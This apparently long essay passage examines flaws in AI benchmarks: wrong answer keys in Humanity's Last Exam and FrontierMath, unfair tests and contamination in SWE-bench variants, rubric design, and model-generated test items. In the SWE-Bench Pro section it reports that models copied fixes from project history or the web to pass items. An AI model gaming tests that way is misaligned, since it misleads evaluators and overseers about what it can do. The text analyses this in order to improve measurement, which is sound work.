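In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos blames the rule for selecting questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also published a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

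Phan and colleagues reply that the true figure is lower. They had students from leading US universities solve samples of 200 questions, and estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18% when several reviewers discussed each question. It rose to 25%, fairly close to FutureHouse's result, when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Phan and colleagues add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search can't confirm them, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

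The point about several reviewers is convincing, and it would apply to any audit of expert questions. The point about unpublished experiments is weaker, because if only the contributor can check an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that gives a different one is wrong. Even 18% is a lot of disputed answers for a set used to rank models that are only a few points apart. The organisers have since paid people to report errors and announced a regularly updated version.

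Wrong answer keys hardly mattered when HLE came out, because o1 scored 8% and GPT-4o 2.7%. Those scores were low partly by design, since both models had been used to filter the questions. GPT-5, which had not, later scored 25.3%. Wrong keys matter much more for strong models. Suppose 15 of 100 questions have wrong keys. A model that can solve 10% of the 85 sound questions fails about 77 of them and is marked wrong on the other 15, so the wrong keys account for about a sixth of its failures. For a model that can solve 90% of the sound questions, they account for nearly two thirds.

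For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers audited model failures on six physics benchmarks and found that most came from bad grading, wrong reference solutions or ambiguous questions. After they corrected or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of HLE rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The second score covers only the questions they kept, so part of the rise comes from dropping questions rather than fixing them. Still, the first score would have led readers to think the model failed about half of these problems, when most of those failures came from faults in the test.

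### FrontierMath: commissioned and private

Makers can also commission hard problems and keep them secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* is a set of mathematics problems, and only 12 of the 338 in the current version are public, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Each Tier 4 problem took a professor or postdoc several weeks of research, according to Digital Applied (2026).

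OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI received all 290 of the problems then in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved 42% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions were held out and 52% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but Tier 4 has only 20 held-out problems, so the 95% interval around 55% is about 22 points either way, and an advantage from access would have to be very large to show up.

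Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because few outsiders can look for them. Errors were originally estimated to affect 7% to 10% of FrontierMath problems, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later the total had reached 42%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, 19 needed correction or removal, so a perfect mathematician might have scored little more than 60% on that tier.

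The corrections raised every model's score but barely changed the ranking, so the faulty version had given a fairly accurate ranking but understated how good each model was.

When the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, already scored 88% on it. In September GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI reports a score of 98% for the model, about one problem short of perfect. About 15 months after the tier was complete, its problems, which took mathematicians several weeks each, no longer separated the best models.

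Epoch AI's next set, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), needs no answer key. It consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, chosen from a list of 652 open problems. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Experts choose problems that are interesting and difficult, and nobody has to know the solutions. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the four other systems solved none.

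### Splitting an answer into criteria

Few kinds of work can be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues (OpenAI, June 2026), instead has a rubric for each of its biology items. The researchers first asked working scientists what they do most often and sorted the replies into seven kinds of work, such as analysis, experimental design and communication. Then 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies, wrote 750 items.

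The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per item. Each criterion should cover a single claim, calculation or decision, and a grader should be able to mark it as met or unmet from the answer alone. The score is the points awarded divided by the points available, and an answer passes if it gets 70%.

In one published item, the model receives measurements of gene activity across a slide of cervical cancer tissue. It has to sort the measured spots into four groups, name the main type of cell in each, and recommend "the 1–2 most promising targeted therapies". An answer earns points for specific findings, such as 10 for identifying two of the groups as tumour and 10 for stating that none consists of immune cells.

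But the rubric also gives points for naming five drug targets and reporting how common each one is inside and outside the tumour. The published version includes detailed criteria for only one target. If the criteria for the other four carry the same points, the rubric totals exactly 100, and a flawless answer that reports on just two targets, as the prompt asks, scores at most 73. That answer would barely pass, and a model that ignored the limit and listed all five would score higher.

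This item, like every other in the set, had at least two rounds of expert review, in which reviewers checked that the prompt asked for whatever the rubric rewarded. Liu and colleagues then had 453 other experts rate the items, and 98.3% of them agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work. But those experts didn't have to solve the items, and a mismatch between prompt and rubric is much easier to notice for someone trying to write the answer.

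GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, scored highest. It earned 57.6% of the points on average, but its pass rate was only 36.1%. GPT-5.5 earned 51.9% of the points and had a pass rate of 25.7%. On 109 items, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but passed fewer than one attempt in five, often because it missed one constraint or made an incomplete calculation. Its pass rate was 45.1% on text-only items and 28.1% on items with files or links. The difference suggests that much of the difficulty was in reading the evidence.

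All five models failed the same 171 items. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark can still measure improvement in better models. It probably can, but given the physics audit, it would be sensible to check the rubrics for those items first. LifeSciBench was less strict than HLE about selecting items that models fail, though, and kept 148 items that three or more of the models passed at least half the time.

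### What experts leave out

Experts tend to write items that are easy to state and grade, often because the benchmark's makers tell them to. HLE banned open-ended questions and asked for short answers, and 41% of its questions are mathematics. Its makers wanted a lot of mathematics, but it is also the subject where hard problems most often have one-line answers. LifeSciBench requires criteria that a grader can mark as met or not met, which leaves little room for judgments such as whether a senior scientist would trust the whole argument. GDPval excludes work that depends on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to colleagues, and so leaves out much ordinary office work.

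Items written by experts also tend to supply context that would be missing in real work, where finding out what the client wants and where the figures are can take most of the morning. Graders judged 89% of GDPval's items to be well specified, and the review process encourages this because a reviewer has to confirm that another professional could do the task with what the prompt provides. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

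The clerk's item has the same problem. Once a reviewer has asked for a note saying that the supplier bills in two instalments, the item no longer tests whether the model thinks to check the earlier invoices. The firm could put the note in a file that the model has to find, or keep versions of the item with and without the note and compare the scores.

Experts write about what they know best. One HLE question, for example, asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. When contributors choose their own topics, the balance of subjects depends on who contributes. GDPval and LifeSciBench limit this effect by fixing their categories before anyone writes an item, although the choice of experts still influences what they cover. LifeSciBench took its writers from drug and biotechnology companies. Its seven scientific domains include medicinal chemistry, assays and clinical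 science but not ecology or plant biology, so a high score would be much more informative to a pharmaceutical company than to a botanist.

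## Items taken from public records of work

Some items can come from work that people have already done. The firm's clerks matched thousands of receipts last year, and each match could become an item, with the receipt as the prompt, the ledger as the accompanying file and the clerk's choice as the reference solution. The firm would need the ledger as it stood before the clerk finished, because a later copy might have a tick beside the right entry. It would also need to look for cases that the clerk settled by phoning the supplier, since the files don't contain that conversation.

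Programming evaluations rely heavily on finished work because software developers record almost everything they do, often in public. These evaluations also have both of the firm's problems.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug fix into an item

Developers of open-source software usually keep their code on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can read it. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files an *issue*. A developer who has a solution proposes it in a *pull request*, often with automated tests, and the project's maintainers discuss it and then merge it into the code or turn it down. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, used these records as follows:

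| Part of the item | Where it comes from | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of the issue | 195 words |
| Starting state | The project's code just before the fix | 438,000 lines in 3,010 files |
| Reference solution | The change that the maintainers merged | 33 lines in 1.7 files |
| Grader | The project's tests, including those that came with the fix | 121 tests |

SWE-bench draws its items from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. To qualify, a pull request had to be merged, resolve an issue and change the project's tests. At least one test also had to fail when run on the code before the change and pass when run on the code after it, since only such a test can detect the fix. This left 2,294 items, about one pull request in 39.

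The model gets the issue and the code but not the tests. It solves the item if its change to the code makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. One good item comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test checks that the function handles this expression correctly, so any proper fix passes.

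Claude 2, the best model tested in 2023, solved 1.96% of the items. Some of the difficulty came from the harness. Claude 2 couldn't browse the code, so a keyword search picked files for it. With the settings used for that score, the search found none of the relevant files in about 65% of the items. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, the score rose to 4.8%.

### SWE-bench Verified

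OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety framework but suspected that some problems were impossible to solve. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems. Three developers independently rated each problem for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any problem that received even one severe rating, which eliminated 68.3% of those reviewed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the roughly 540 remaining problems.

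Unfair tests were the more common complaint, affecting 61.1% of the problems, compared with 38.3% for vague descriptions. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The test requires the function to issue a warning with the exact wording that the developers worked out while discussing the pull request. A model that sees only the issue has almost no chance of producing that wording.

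Removing a problem whenever one reviewer objects also removes some sound problems. If three reviewers each wrongly object to one sound problem in ten, independently of one another, about 27% of the sound problems will be removed. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the problems that remained. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from easier problems.

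### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any problems they flagged. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws.

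That figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The other 362 probably have fewer unfair tests, because o3 solved them reliably. But some of their tests could be too lax, which would make a problem look easy and keep it out of this audit.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One of these problems comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of how the code fits together. A user asked for the diagrams to include type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added them wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. That name doesn't appear in the user's request, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails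 before the tests start.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, the SymPy function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, and a user reported that the function left it out. The pull request fixed this bug and two others from separate reports. Its tests cover all three, but the prompt includes only the report about the missing zero. Models often fix that bug and then fail the tests for the other two.

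### Models that remember the fix

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model added it to its solution. It had evidently learned this from Django's public release notes or code, which let it meet a requirement it couldn't have worked out from the prompt.

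To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference solution and the tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much the replies revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

All three models had memorized some of the material. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of a problem's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. The published example for GPT-5.2 is less striking, because most of the fix follows from the hint it was given, that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. However, the model also added a check for a missing password, which is in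 the real fix but not in the hint.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, so the experiment shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to scores. The company had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems. Jimenez and colleagues had hoped to avoid this by adding issues newer than a model's training data. When they compared problems from before and after 2023, most models did about equally well on both, but GPT-4, tested on a sample of a quarter of the items, solved 1.96% of the earlier problems and none of the later ones.

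After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Other developers' scores kept rising, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026). At that score, the model failed only 25 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that the engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

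OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI with more protection against contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides its 1,865 problems into a public set of 731, a held-out set of 858 from different projects, and a commercial set of 276 from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups.

The public and held-out problems come from projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. It's a fairly weak barrier, since the code is still on the web. OpenAI probed for contamination and found some, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified. The best models scored over 40% on the public set and under 20% on the commercial one. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the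 difficulty of business software, but it would also appear if the models had memorised public code.

Scale AI's staff rewrote each description to avoid unfair tests, adding a list of requirements and, where necessary, the function names that the tests expect. In cost-limited runs, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public problems with these additions and 8.4% without them. So about two thirds of its successes depended on information missing from the basic description.

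OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a subsequent audit of this set. The report dates from June or early July 2026, since it cites a score that Claude Fable 5 set in June, and a company blog post, Hyrax (2026), discussed its findings on 9 July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents then examined those problems by running the tests and reading the code, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five software engineers independently reviewed each one. The agents' review marked 200 as broken (27.4% of the public set), and the engineers marked 249 (34.1%).

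Besides unfair tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found prompts that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour, and tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 problems that the filter let through. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%. Lax tests may explain some of the difference, since they don't make a problem unsolvable.

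### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the items are broken

The best score on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5. If every broken problem were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%.

A score of 80.3% on 731 problems means about 144 failures. Even if all of them were on broken problems, the model must have passed the rest of the broken ones:

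| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken problems | 200 | 249 |
| Broken problems that the model must have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Problems broken mainly by lax tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that these lax tests can't explain | 26 | 36 |

The figures in the second and fourth rows are minimums. Lax tests can account for many of the passes, but by either count the model also passed dozens of problems that had some other fault. It may have guessed what the tests required from the project's naming conventions. OpenAI accepts, for example, that some models might come up with the name `get_annotation` by themselves. The model may also have remembered the real change from its training data.

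Some models looked up the answer. A project's files normally include a history of its changes, and in SWE-Bench Pro this history could contain the fix. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that models had copied solutions from it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes how the developers of a scientific model changed the official software environment to prevent this.

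Hyrax reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. In 63% of its successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so a 14-point fall suggests that the model could have produced most of those fixes without retrieving them, either by solving the problems or by remembering the fixes from training.

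### Why the faults keep coming back

Developers' issues and tests can be faulty as test items when a benchmark's makers give the issue to a model that can't see the discussion and use the tests to grade its solution. Developers write issues, changes and tests for each other, so none of these has to make sense alone. An issue can be vague when people can ask questions underneath it. A pull request can fix three bugs at once because the reviewers can see all three. Its tests check the change the developer just made, so they can use that change's function names and exact messages. They don't have to accept other valid solutions because nobody else is writing one.

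Adding the missing information makes the test fairer, but it also means the model doesn't have to find out what the user wants. The same is true of items that experts write.

Even so, these records provide problems that real users had, and the model has to find the few lines of code that matter among hundreds of thousands. The supply is also large. Jimenez and colleagues gathered 19,000 further examples for training from 37 other projects. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended the method to seven programming languages, with 1,632 checked problems for testing and 4,723 for training. A computer can also grade every attempt by running the tests, whereas a single expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour.

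Most items are rejected when people check them. One pull request in 39 passed the automatic filters, a little under a third of the resulting items passed the 2024 review, and the 2026 audit found faults in about a sixth of those. At these rates, at most about one pull request in 150 yields a sound item. The 2024 review alone took more than 5,000 separate readings.

Test items can also come from finished work that has no issue or pull request. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, starts from 48 published computer science papers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the benchmark's makers delete the code for each paper's main contribution and give an agent five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48. The deleted code sets the performance to beat, so an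 unusual solution can pass if it works well enough. But the papers are public, so a model may still remember their methods.

### FrontierCode: would the maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode, from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, also uses real software projects, but their maintainers build the items. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers chose tasks from 36 projects, sometimes combining several pull requests, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro and come with the project's general rules on testing and style.

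A code change can pass the tests and still not be good enough to use. Lu and colleagues cite METR's finding that models with high scores on earlier benchmarks often write code that maintainers would reject. For FrontierCode, the maintainers therefore write a rubric for each task and mark some criteria as blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it. An answer that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other answer's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

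Programs run the project's tests, look for edits to files unrelated to the task, and run the model's own tests on the old code. The model's tests should fail on the old code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. Another language model judges qualities that programs can't check, such as readability. It can also adapt the project's tests to a valid solution that uses different names, which would have helped with the pylint problem.

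In one task, the model has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new destination. The maintainer treats this as a reason to block the change.

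The prompt doesn't state that rule, so FrontierCode has hidden requirements too. But SWE-bench inherited its hidden requirements by accident, whereas a FrontierCode maintainer decided that a competent contributor should infer this one, and other reviewers approved it. Their judgment is a much better reason to test for the rule, although two good programmers might still disagree about whether breaking it deserves a zero.

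Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, describes a new version with tasks from 55% more projects and 43% more blockers. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers kept finding cases that the original developers had overlooked, including a security hole that Cognition reported to the project. Merged code is evidently not a reliable answer key, even when the maintainers are happy with it.

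Here are the scores for some of the models that Cognition tested on both the new version and the one before it:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly, with 28 points between the top and bottom of this table instead of 10.

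These scores aren't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A model would also score 45.5% if it cleared every blocker on half the tasks and earned 91% of the available points on those. Scores may also depend on the harness, the agent program that a model runs in. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that different models ran in different harnesses in that version, and that a run scored zero if the model consulted a source containing the solution.

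Lu and colleagues state that FrontierCode's error rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but they describe this rate in one place as counting wrong solutions that pass and in another as counting all grading mistakes. Outsiders can't easily check which is right because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

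## Items generated by models and programs

A clerk takes half an hour to write one item about a payment that covers several receipts, while a short program could make thousands in a few seconds. For each item, the program would invent three receipts, add up the amounts, enter the total in a made-up ledger among fifty other payments, and store that entry as the reference solution. The answer is correct by construction, and no model can have memorised a newly generated ledger. But the invented receipts may look nothing like the firm's. A language model could make them more realistic by adding supplier names, odd abbreviations and a handwritten tip at the bottom, but someone would then have to check that it hadn't changed the total.

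### From specification to spot check

Generation pipelines differ in detail, but a complete one has about six steps:

1. The makers specify the kinds of item they want and gather seed material, such as older items, documents or records of real events.
2. A model or program drafts items, each with a reference solution.
3. Programs check the format and, where possible, recompute the answers. Other models try the items and flag any that seem ambiguous or wrong.
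4. A program removes near-duplicates by comparing the items' wording or meaning.
5. The makers run the items on several models and ask for harder or easier ones as needed.
6. People read a random sample to estimate how many faulty items remain.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write test items. They condensed existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs into "domain cards", which list each field's topics and terms. Six to eight models then wrote items for each field, with quotas for topic, format, difficulty and the share of trick questions. After each batch, a program identified unfilled quotas and requested more items to fill them. At least ten models answered every item, and filtering kept 14,893 of the 16,669 items.

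Two people then read a sample. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five of the 146 items that both rated, or 3.4%. The raters gave the same verdict on 97% of the items, but their agreement after correction for chance was only 0.32. These figures imply that both raters found a fatal flaw in only one item. With so few flaws, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 8%. At 3.4%, a set of 15,000 items would have about 500 bad ones.

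Item quality also depends on the generator. The filters rejected 3.5% of the items from GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those from a Qwen3 model. Models that were better at answering questions were only somewhat better at writing them. The rank correlation between the two abilities was about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

### Where the answers come from

In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic popularised generated test sets with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had models write 154 sets of questions, mostly about tendencies such as flattering the user, and crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Most labels only recorded which answer showed the behaviour. A capability test needs correct answers to hard questions, which generation pipelines obtain in several ways.

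One way to generate test items is to have a program fill in templates and compute the answers. *FactoryBench* (2026) has 69,691 items about sensor recordings from robot arms, all made from 21 templates. In one template, the model must predict what a given sensor will read a certain number of milliseconds after the part of the recording it sees ends. A program fills in the sensor and the delay, then looks up the answer in the rest of the recording.

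A second method gives the model writing the questions a document that the model being tested won't have. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, split a document into sections and had a model list the topics in each. For every topic, the model then wrote a difficult question, an answer and a justification. From a passage about the Seven Years' War, one model generated a question about the year in which French naval deployments defended the fortress of Louisbourg. The passage gives the year, so the model was unlikely to get the answer wrong, but the question tests little beyond memory.

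A third method is to simulate a system, so that the test's makers know what happened in it. *SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tests whether models can explain a computer failure from the system's logs, the running record that software keeps of its own activity. Companies rarely share such logs, but engineers often publish reports after an outage, and the researchers chose 90 of these. For each report, GPT-5.2 wrote a structured description of the system and the failure, then a simulator that followed the description. The simulators produced logs averaging 56,000 lines. GPT-5.2 also wrote the reference summary from the same description, so it didn't have to work out the cause from the log.

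Other generators search for questions that models fail. In AutoBencher, from Stanford University in 2024, a model proposes topics, writes questions with the help of outside sources, tests other models on them, and uses the scores to choose the next topics. This finds weak spots that nobody thought to look for, but as with Humanity's Last Exam, a question with a wrong answer key also looks like a weak spot. In BenchBench, the filters rejected 19% of the trick questions and 8% of the ordinary ones.

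### Ten thousand items from thirteen templates

*Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds tests for robots, drones and self-driving cars. For questions about images and recordings, construction took 38 to 160 minutes per 10,000, with an average of 86. The system used about 1,145 tokens per accepted item, or roughly two pages of text. Tasks that a model carries out in a simulated home took much longer to build, at one and a half hours for 20.

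The speed comes partly from templates. The home navigation set has 13 templates, so with 10,000 items, each would supply about 770. Items from the same template differ in rooms and objects but require much the same reasoning, and a model that misinterprets one template can get hundreds of items wrong. Like DROP questions that share a passage, these items aren't independent, so the usual margin of error would be far too narrow.

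A model that writes test items freely tends to repeat its own patterns. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write texts for translation and told them to vary the topic, length and style. In Bemba and Aymara, languages with little text online, each model's texts were more similar to each other than to the other models' texts, even across topics. In 22.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts, the same four-word sequences came up at least ten times.

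Quotas make generated items more varied, but only in ways the makers thought of. Real seed material works better. For example, each of the 90 SLS-Bench tasks has a different system and a different failure, both taken from the report the task is based on. Xu and colleagues had some success with another method, generating four times as many texts as they needed and keeping those least like the others.

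The simulated logs still differ from real ones. Iakovlev and colleagues compared them with logs from 14 real systems and found similar message lengths and a similar number of variable parts per message. But the simulated logs had fewer kinds of message, and these occurred more evenly. The researchers had deliberately simulated only the part of the system involved in the failure. That leaves out most of the irrelevant messages in a production log, and a large part of an engineer's job is picking out the important lines from among them.

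### Items that models can answer without the evidence

Generated questions can give away their answers. A model that writes four options may make the right one longest, or a template may name the robot in its introduction and then ask which robot it is. FactoryBench leaves out the introduction for that question. It also selects each stretch of recording to include the fault, because in early trials some stretches missed it, which made those items impossible to answer and the benchmark look harder than it was.

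To find other shortcuts, they replaced nearly all the sensor readings in 400 items with random drift and left the questions, options and answers unchanged. A model that had been using the readings should then do much worse. On questions about what would have happened if a fault had occurred, all four models fell 8 to 18 points, from above chance to below it.

When the real readings were replaced with noise, scores on the simplest questions, about what the machine is doing, hardly changed. FactoryBench takes this as a sign that the wording gives much of the answer away. That seems doubtful, because with the real readings the models had scored between 16 points below chance and 3 points above it. If the wording had helped much, they would have done better. More likely, they couldn't read the signals in the first place, so losing them made no difference.

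A robotics expert with analysis software provided better evidence that the answers are in the readings, scoring 96% on a sample of 13 of these simple questions. The best model scored 71%. On ten of the "what would have happened" questions, the expert scored 62.5% and the best model 67.5%. The reference answers to those questions come from running the robot again with a fault added. No two runs start in exactly the same state, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

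Embodied-BenchForge has a similar check, in which a model tries to answer each question without the picture. When Jiang and colleagues turned this check off while building a set of questions about drone images, the share of items that met the system's own requirements dropped from 93.7% to 73.5%.

### Answers that the generator can't vouch for

A program can multiply 61 by 89 and ask for the factors of 5,429, so it knows the answer to a question that is harder to solve than to set. This works in any field where building a problem is easier than solving it. Elsewhere, a model that writes a hard question has to solve it as well, and its drafts get worse as they get harder. BenchBench's counts show this clearly:

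| Difficulty stated by the generator | Items generated | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple recall) | 2,272 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 16.0% |
| 5 (many steps) | 1,554 | 19.9% |

Some of the rejected items may have been sound but too hard for the checking models. Either way, filtering makes the set easier than its makers planned.

One remedy is to check items repeatedly. In SLS-Bench, a verifier compares each draft with a list of requirements and sends it back if it finds a problem. A draft has to pass several times in a row, because drafts that had passed once often failed the next check. If a verifier detects a certain flaw 60% of the time, one check misses it 40% of the time, but ten independent checks all miss it only about once in 10,000 times. Repeating the check doesn't help with flaws the verifier can't recognize.

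Iakovlev and colleagues tested the verifier by inserting errors into 50 accepted drafts of each type, and it caught 98% of the errors. This is good evidence that the verifier detects errors people think of, but weaker evidence about errors that GPT-5.2 makes and then overlooks, since the same model wrote and checked the drafts.

Paying people to check the answers to generated questions removes much of the saving. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, write new versions of two reading tests. They revised the instructions until all 16 questions in a trial sample for one test were valid, but in a larger sample only 88.7% were. They paid three people to answer each question to find out which ones had a clear answer. This cost about $4 a question, while writing the questions had cost almost nothing.

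### Favouring the generator's relatives

Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages. All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. Claude's average rank among the three models was 1.12 on its own test, but 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's.

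Part of a model's advantage on its own test comes from grading and part from the texts. Having an independent program grade the translations removed most of Claude's advantage, which fell from 0.55 places to 0.09, but little of GPT-4.1's, which fell from 0.29 to 0.24. Choosing more varied texts also helped. GPT-4.1's advantage was 0.30 places on its 50 most repetitive texts and 0.20 on its 50 most varied.

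The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, probably because they all write varied English. In a separate test with chatbot prompts, however, GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it, whether the prompts were in English, Korean or Bemba.

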